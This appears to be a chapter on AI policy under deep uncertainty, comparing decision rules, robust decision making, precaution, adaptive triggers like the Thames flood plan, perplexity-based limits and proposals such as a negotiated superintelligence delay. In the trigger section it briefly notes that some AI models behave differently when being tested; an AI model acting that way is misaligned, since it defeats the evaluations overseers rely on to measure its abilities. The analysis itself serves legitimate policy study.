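Suppose a government can do nothing, pay for monitoring and preparation, or put strict limits on the most capable AI systems now. Danger may never come, may come decades from now after a persuasive warning, or may come decades from now without one. The costs below are invented and include both the cost of the policy and any harm that still happens.

| Policy | Danger never comes | Comes late, with warning | Comes late, without warning |
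|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 60 | 100 |
| Monitoring and preparation | 2 | 20 | 80 |
| Strict limits | 20 | 25 | 40 |

A very cautious official might choose the policy with the smallest worst-case loss. The worst-case losses are 100, 80 and 40, so the official would choose strict limits.

Another official might want to minimize the greatest regret, where regret is the difference between what a policy costs in a given future and what the best policy for that future would have cost. If danger comes with a warning, monitoring is the best policy and costs 20, so doing nothing has a regret of 40 and strict limits a regret of 5. Across all three futures, the greatest regret is 60 for doing nothing, 40 for monitoring and 20 for strict limits, so this official would also choose strict limits.

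Neither rule uses probabilities, so nobody has to agree on them. But for the same reason, both rules would still favour strict limits if everyone agreed that the chance of danger was one in a billion.

An odder fault of the regret rule is that adding an option the official would reject can change which of the others it recommends. Suppose the government considers a fourth option, subsidising faster AI progress, which gains 25 if danger never comes but costs 90 if danger comes with a warning and 100 if it comes without one. Its greatest regret is 70, so the official would reject it. But the possible gain of 25 raises the regret of strict limits in the safe future to 45, and monitoring becomes the best choice, with a greatest regret of 40.

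Officials who accept a probability can compare average costs instead. With a 10% chance of danger, split evenly between the two dangerous futures, doing nothing costs 8 on average, monitoring 6.8 and strict limits 21.25. For any chance of danger *p*, split the same way, the three averages are 80*p*, 2 + 48*p* and 20 + 12.5*p*. Monitoring is cheapest if *p* is between about 6% and 51%. Officials who put the chance at 10% and 40% can therefore agree to fund monitoring, but one who puts it at 3% would disagree with both, because doing nothing is cheapest at that probability.

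People can also dispute the even split between danger that comes with a warning and danger that comes without one. If the danger would always come without warning, monitoring is the best policy when the chance of danger is between about 9% and 31%. If it would always come with a warning, monitoring is best at any chance above about 5%. So between about 9% and 31%, monitoring is best whatever the split.

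These thresholds depend on the invented costs. If 100 stands for the $8,000 trillion at which the earlier example valued eight billion lives, then monitoring costs $160 trillion when danger never comes, which is more than the world produces in a year. If monitoring costs 0.02 instead of 2, which is still $1.6 trillion, it is better than doing nothing once the chance of danger exceeds about 0.07%. Even the sceptics in the 2023 experiment, who put the chance at 0.12%, would then choose monitoring.

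The table therefore can't show that monitoring is the right policy for AI. It does show that people can disagree widely about probabilities and still agree on a policy, and that the cost of a policy can matter as much as the chance of danger.

### Testing a policy against many futures

Lempert and his colleagues at the research organisation RAND developed a more thorough way to do this, called robust decision making. A robust policy does acceptably well across many different futures, though it may be best in none of them. Analysts look for one in roughly these steps:

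1. They list the policies to compare, the uncertainties nobody controls, the measures of success, and the possible relationships that connect them.
2. A computer combines these into hundreds or even millions of scenarios. Each scenario pairs one policy with one guess about how the world works.
3. The analysts compare the policies in every scenario, often by their regret, and pick one that seems to do reasonably well across most of them.
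4. They search for the futures in which that policy does worst.
5. They change the policy to deal with those futures, often by letting it respond to new information, and test it again.
6. When they can't improve it further, they work out how likely the remaining bad futures would have to be before another policy became the better choice.

Lempert and colleagues tried this approach on economic growth and the environment over the 21st century. RAND experts stood in for people with different opinions, and the analysts scored each policy on several measures, including one that covered only people in rich countries and one that covered the whole world and the environment. None of the fixed policies, which ranged from staying the course to a crash effort, was robust. A policy of allowing no increase in pollution also did badly in some futures. The analysts then tried adding a "safety valve", which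 relaxes the target if meeting it proves too expensive. This did better, but they still searched for the futures where it did worst and tested it against surprises.

The same steps work on the AI table. Monitoring does worst if danger is likely and comes without warning, when it costs 80 compared with 40 for strict limits. The last step shows that if all danger comes without warning, strict limits are cheaper only when the probability of danger exceeds 31%. Officials then need to judge only whether the probability is above 31%.

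The method is less reliable for AI than for pollution, because analysts have no comparable model for building the scenarios. Adding more scenarios doesn't help if they all rest on the same mistake about how AI systems behave. Whether a policy does "reasonably well" also depends on the measure. A policy that does well in 99 of 100 futures but allows extinction in the other might look robust if analysts count futures, and reckless if they judge it by the worst one.

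### Precaution and its repair

Many officials prefer to start from the precautionary principle, which also lets them act without agreed probabilities. The mild version in the 1992 Rio Declaration says that governments should not postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage just because full scientific certainty is lacking. Stronger versions require precautions whenever an activity might cause harm, and make its proponents prove that it is safe.

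The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein accepted the mild version of the precautionary principle as sensible, but argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the strong version forbids everything, including precaution itself. A ban on advanced AI might prevent a catastrophe. It might also delay cures, or leave people without a tool they need against a pandemic, and nobody can prove that it won't. Sunstein thought the strong version seems to give clear advice only because people overlook some of the risks. They notice dangers they can easily picture, and they pay more attention to losses than to benefits they might never receive.

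Sunstein's repair was a narrower rule for catastrophes whose probability regulators can't estimate. Regulators should compare the worst case under each policy and avoid any that is much worse than another, unless avoiding it is extraordinarily burdensome. In the table, strict limits reduce the worst-case loss from 80 to 40 but cause a loss of 20 if danger never comes. Whether to adopt them depends on whether a loss of 20 is extraordinarily burdensome, which the rule leaves to judgement. The rule is still an improvement on looking only at the worst case, because a large enough burden can rule out a precaution.

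The philosopher Huw Price (2023) defends a different kind of precaution in *Big Bang, Low Bar*. He argues that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the less likely it must be before people can safely ignore it. He uses commercial aviation as a rough guide. With about 100,000 flights a day and three serious accidents a year, the risk is about one in ten million per flight, and he thinks an acceptable risk to the whole species should be no higher.

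He also compares AI with the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 after managers overruled engineers who had warned that its seals could fail in the cold. NASA's managers said they aimed for a risk of one in 100,000 per launch, while engineers whom the physicist Richard Feynman surveyed estimated the risk at about one in 100. The engineers had no large statistical trials to support them, but dismissing them for that reason would have been reckless.

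Price's comparison is a good argument for investigating a risk that serious experts raise, but a weaker one for expensive restrictions. Postponing a launch until warmer weather would have cost NASA little, and the engineers could point to a particular part and temperature. Sunstein's objection also applies to a one-in-ten-million standard, since nobody could show that a long pause in AI development met that standard either.

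### How London plans for a rising sea

The Thames Estuary 2100 plan, which protects London from flooding, is a working example of adaptive policy, in which planners decide in advance what observations will trigger the next step. The planners expected extreme water levels to rise by about 90 centimetres by 2100, but their first worst-case estimate was 4.2 metres, which they later reduced to 2.7. Building for the worst case might have wasted a lot of money, but the defences might have failed if they were designed only for the expected rise.

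The planners avoided choosing between the two. Raising the existing walls was worthwhile in almost any future, so it came first. If the water rose further, engineers could rotate the Thames Barrier past its normal closed position to hold back higher tides, and later improve or replace it. The routes don't diverge until the sea has risen by more than half a metre, and even then planners can switch between some of them cheaply. Meanwhile they keep the options open, for example by considering whether to buy land that a new barrier might need.

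Each decision must come early enough to finish the work in time. Suppose, with invented figures, that London needs a new barrier once the sea has risen by 90 centimetres, the sea is rising by one centimetre a year, and the barrier takes thirty years to plan and build. The government must then decide when the rise reaches 60 centimetres. If the sea starts rising twice as fast, the government must decide at 30 centimetres. The trigger is the dangerous level minus the change expected during the lead time.

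The Environment Agency, which runs the plan, checks its indicators every five years and updates the plan every ten. The agency's *Taking an adaptive approach* lists sea level, population, buildings, wildlife habitat and the condition of the flood defences among the indicators. The ten-year review found that sea-level rise had accelerated over the last few decades and that climate change was making the defences deteriorate faster.

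*Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* reports that the Environment Agency brought the deadline for raising defences upstream of the Thames Barrier forward from 2065 to 2050. The agency also moved the decision about the barrier's future from 2050 to 2040 to give ten more years for planning and approval, although the chosen option still has to be working by 2070. For defences downstream, it now allows ten to fifteen years for planning instead of five.

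So even engineers working with familiar technology had underestimated how long they needed. The review also showed the benefit of waiting to choose. Two options for the barrier had looked best in 2012, but by 2023 the costs and benefits of all the options were much closer, and the Environment Agency kept them all open. Reviews have continued, and in August 2026 the agency added a summary of the fifteen-year monitoring review to its *Thames Estuary 2100 (TE2100)* (2023).

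### Setting triggers for AI

The closest equivalent in AI is the if-then commitment. In a 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Holden Karnofsky described it as a promise that if an AI model gains a certain dangerous ability, its developer will have specified safeguards in place, and will delay the model if they aren't ready. For example, if a model could guide a beginner through making a weapon of mass destruction, its developer would have to stop people from using it that way. People who doubt that models will gain this ability can accept the commitment because they expect it to affect them little.

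The trigger is harder to set for AI than for the Thames. Suppose the length of task that AI can complete doubles every six months, and a safeguard takes two years to prepare. Developers must start preparing it when AI can handle tasks one-sixteenth as long as the dangerous ones. If the length doubles every three months, they must start at 1/256 of the dangerous length. A sudden acceleration could leave almost no time to prepare. Some AI models also behave differently when they are being tested, which makes their abilities harder to measure than the level of a river.

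In November 2026 OpenAI's leaders proposed triggers that the whole industry could share. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Urges Industry Limits on AI Development* (2026) reported that Jakub Pachocki wanted to base limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reported that a week later Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for labs to agree on limits to superintelligence, with safeguards required before each step up.

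To calculate perplexity, researchers give a model some text and record the probability *p* it assigns to each next piece of the text. The loss is the average of −ln *p*, and perplexity is *e* raised to that loss. A model that always gave the correct piece a probability of one in four would have a loss of about 1.39 and a perplexity of 4. Better predictions mean lower perplexity, so under a limit, developers could not go below a set perplexity until they could understand and monitor their models well enough.

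Limits based on perplexity have advantages over the computing-power thresholds that some governments adopted. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR employee who called perplexity a much better basis for limits than computing power alone, since much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using computing power more efficiently. Perplexity would reflect many of those gains, which a limit on computing power would miss.

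Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December by publishing his company's own figures and offering to work on shared measures. But *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) also described three drawbacks of perplexity as a measure. It covers only the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and leaves out the later reinforcement learning that teaches the model to write code or solve scientific problems. Developers could also game the measure, and a limit would push them towards more reinforcement learning.

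Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* gives a rough estimate of how much progress a cap on perplexity would miss. Among downloadable AI models with the same perplexity, scores on an index of general capability rose about 52% as fast as they did for the best downloadable models overall (plausible range 35% to 75%). If the same were true of the leading companies' models, a cap could at most halve the speed of progress, and a dangerous ability ten years away would then be about nineteen years away. Ivanov doubts that the result will apply to those models, partly because companies would put more effort into later training if a cap left them no other way to improve.

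Whether a preset limit is worthwhile depends partly on how well capability is measured. Suppose the government in the table adds a preset limit to its monitoring, so that strict limits start automatically at a certain level of capability even if nobody has seen a warning. This reduces the cost of unannounced danger from 80 to 50, but safe AI may also reach that level, and holding it back is expensive. If safe AI is rarely held back, and the policy costs 4 when danger never comes, the preset limit is worth adding once the chance of danger exceeds about 12%. If safe AI is often held back and the policy costs 12, the chance has to exceed 40%. A poor measure could therefore make an otherwise sensible limit an expensive mistake, which is a reason to fund better measures before agreeing on the level that triggers it.

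### What Congress asked for

US law already requires the federal government to assess global catastrophic and existential risks over the next thirty years. Congress passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act in December 2022 as part of that year's defence bill. The Act requires the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency to coordinate the assessment, with separate estimates of how likely the risks are and how much harm they would do. Officials must repeat the assessment every ten years.

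Thirty years is a long horizon for a government, but it covers only part of the danger that forecasters expect. The first assessment covers the period to the early 2050s, and the LEAP experts expect 60% of this century's risk of a global catastrophe from AI to come after 2050. Later assessments matter because they cover more of that period. One made in the early 2030s would extend to the 2060s.

RAND published the first assessment, *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*, in 2024. It covered AI, nuclear war, severe pandemics, rapid climate change, asteroid and comet impacts, and supervolcanoes. RAND concluded that the overall risk had been growing and would probably keep growing over the next decade. It treated AI partly as something that could make other catastrophes more likely or more severe, and stressed how uncertain the danger was. Among other things, RAND recommended doing more research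 and using planning methods that still work when officials can't remove the uncertainty.

That is sound advice, but AI needs to be assessed much more often than every ten years. Much of the planning Congress required also concerns how to feed, shelter and protect people after a disaster. Such plans would help after a pandemic or nuclear war but would do little about a permanent loss of control to AI, which people would have to prevent.

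### Whether distant risks crowd out present harms

Even small preparations take some attention, and critics argue that distant dangers already get too much. AlgorithmWatch, which campaigns for accountability in the use of algorithms, makes the best-developed version of this complaint. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) say they take long-term risks seriously but object to how longtermists reason about them.

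Some critics argue that people who treat AGI as inevitable stop asking whether anyone should build it and ask only how to make it safe. They also think calculations about extinction make guesses look more precise than they are and let vast numbers of future people outweigh any violation of rights today. Such calculations favour values that are easy to count, though they look neutral because everybody opposes extinction. They also suit AI companies, which can fund research on a remote catastrophe without changing how they make money now.

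This is a fair objection to arguments that rest on enormous numbers of future people. It is weaker against the ordinary cost-benefit case, in which a safety programme has to compete for funding with hospitals and schools on the same terms. The complaint about inevitability is also wrong about people who want an international pause, since they think governments can choose when, or whether, superintelligence arrives.

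Loi and colleagues argue that violations of rights could weaken democracies, which might then be unable to cooperate against an existential threat. They find this path about as plausible as an AI pursuing the wrong goals, but think researchers give it far less attention because it is harder to model. If they are right, some work on present harms would also reduce the distant risk, and anyone who budgeted for the two separately would overlook that benefit.

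Experiments can partly test whether attention to extinction reduces concern about other harms. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi ran three with 10,800 people, published in 2025 as *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. Participants read headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, about its immediate effects on society, or about its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms. In every case, participants worried much more about immediate harms than about catastrophe.

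These experiments are good evidence that ordinary readers can worry about both existential risk and present harms, but they don't address AlgorithmWatch's complaint about money and access. Loi and colleagues point out that Open Philanthropy had directed $336 million to AI safety research, and that a fellow it funded worked for one of the four senators who led the Senate's work on AI policy. A minister with one bill to pass this year can't divide attention as easily as someone reading headlines. But the $336 million crowded out work on present harms only if donors would otherwise have spent it there, and nobody has shown that they would.

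Price thinks it is a mistake to separate present risks from distant ones, since the same regulators will have to deal with both and early choices about a technology limit later choices. Stix and Maas turn this into a practical proposal, using Sunstein's idea, from constitutional law, of an incompletely theorised agreement. People who disagree about principles can still agree on a particular action, as governments did when they adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. One person might support limits on publishing dangerous AI research because of fraud and abuse today, and another because of what later systems might do.

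Stix and Maas suggest that people worried about present harms and those worried about distant ones could also work together on military AI, on protecting public debate from disinformation, and on stopping governments or companies from using AI to manipulate citizens. Preventing such manipulation matters both to people who fear for privacy now and to those who fear that one group could eventually make its values permanent. Division can also reduce researchers' influence, as Stix and Maas think happened in nanotechnology in the early 2000s after a bitter public argument over what the technology could do.

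Stix and Maas acknowledge that such agreements can break down when AI changes and the partners discover that they wanted different things. They also acknowledge that an agreement can end a debate that might have led both sides to a better policy. An agreement to require a particular test or report is much more useful than one that developers should be "responsible", which settles almost nothing. But even specific agreements won't cover every measure against a distant catastrophe, because some, such as a treaty to delay superintelligence, do little for someone refused a loan by a biased algorithm.

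### Resilience or a negotiated delay

People with different views of AI can favour very different policies, as two programmes show. Narayanan and Kapoor set out the first in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did, because businesses and institutions adopt new tools slowly even when the tools improve quickly. They want governments to focus on resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it.

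This includes stronger defences against cyberattacks and biological threats, protection for whistleblowers, accident reporting, and research to reduce uncertainty about the risks. Narayanan and Kapoor oppose restricting powerful AI to a few companies because those companies could become single points of failure and everyone else would have weaker defences. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they also support forecasting nearer milestones, such as AI's effects on jobs, and want governments to respond faster to new evidence.

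Most of these measures are cheap and useful even if AI never threatens anyone's survival. But the programme depends on people being able to survive harm and learn from it, so it offers much less protection if the first serious failure leaves no chance to recover. Another drawback is that it allows developers to release models that nobody can later recall. So far, AI's abilities have grown much faster than its effects on national output and employment, which supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view of adoption. But slow adoption gives little reassurance if a single system in a laboratory could cause the catastrophe before most businesses had adopted it.

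The second programme starts from the opposite expectation. In *AI 2040*, Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) describe a future in which the United States and China delay the arrival of superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. They recommend this course, which they call Plan A, and think it plausible enough to aim for. In Axios' *First look* (2026), Larsen says the aim is to spread development over perhaps a decade instead of a single year, so that governments have time to deal with safety, unemployment and the concentration of power.

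The delay depends on controlling computer chips. According to *Introducing Plan A*, the United States and China would first locate almost all their AI chips and then move them to licensed data centres, where each side could send auditors. Monitoring equipment, which would take one to two years to develop, would show what the chips were doing. Other auditors would watch the factories to ensure that new chips also went to these data centres. The United States could then be confident that it had accounted for at least 98.5% of China's chips.

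The remaining 1.5% might matter more over time. If researchers tripled the efficiency of AI training every year, the hidden chips could do as much after about four years as China's whole stock could when the deal began. Slower research would lengthen that period, but inspectors would probably have to watch researchers as well as chips.

Plan A is far more ambitious than resilience and could do more harm. About 600 million people would die during a ten-year delay at today's rate. If superintelligence could have prevented half of those deaths, the delay would save more of the people alive today than it lost only if it lowered the chance of extinction by at least 3.75 percentage points. A reduction that large is plausible to someone who puts the risk at 20% but impossible to someone who puts it at 0.12%. The calculation probably exaggerates the harm, because Plan A lets people keep using very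 capable AI. Even with the limits, Kokotajlo and colleagues expect world output to grow around 70% a year during the 2030s, or about 200-fold over the decade. Rodriguez and Cox describe the decade as time to solve alignment, spread the technology's power widely and keep the changes reversible.

Those growth figures are extraordinary, and so are the political assumptions. A commenter on the announcement pointed out that American leaders would have to accept by 2028 that there was a race to superintelligence and that it was inseparable from relations with China. The commenter thought a government that believed this would be more likely to take over the AI companies than to leave them in private hands.

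Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that verification can show whether each country is keeping a deal, but the countries must first agree on who keeps the lead, who sets the thresholds and who shares in the gains. Plan A would attract China by giving Chinese firms access to algorithms and time to catch up. Washington would probably reject those concessions, while Beijing would see a deal that preserved America's lead as a way of holding China back.

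Some proposals go further than Plan A. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would prevent superintelligence until developers could build it safely, with no fixed end date. It is unusually frank about the drawbacks, which include lost benefits, a risk of authoritarian misuse, the end of America's technological lead, leaks of sensitive information through inspections, and losses for industry and investors. It accepts these drawbacks because it considers a race to superintelligence more dangerous.

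If superintelligence is decades away, Plan A's timetable is too early. A deal signed in 2028 to cover a danger in the 2060s would have to survive more than thirty years of elections, rivalry and technical change, and for most of that time it would restrain systems that weren't dangerous. A government could still develop the monitoring equipment now and negotiate the treaty later. Narayanan and Kapoor might object that once governments can control every large computer, they will be tempted to do so without good reason. Legislators could reduce that danger by deciding in advance what evidence would justify using the equipment and who besides the government would have to agree.
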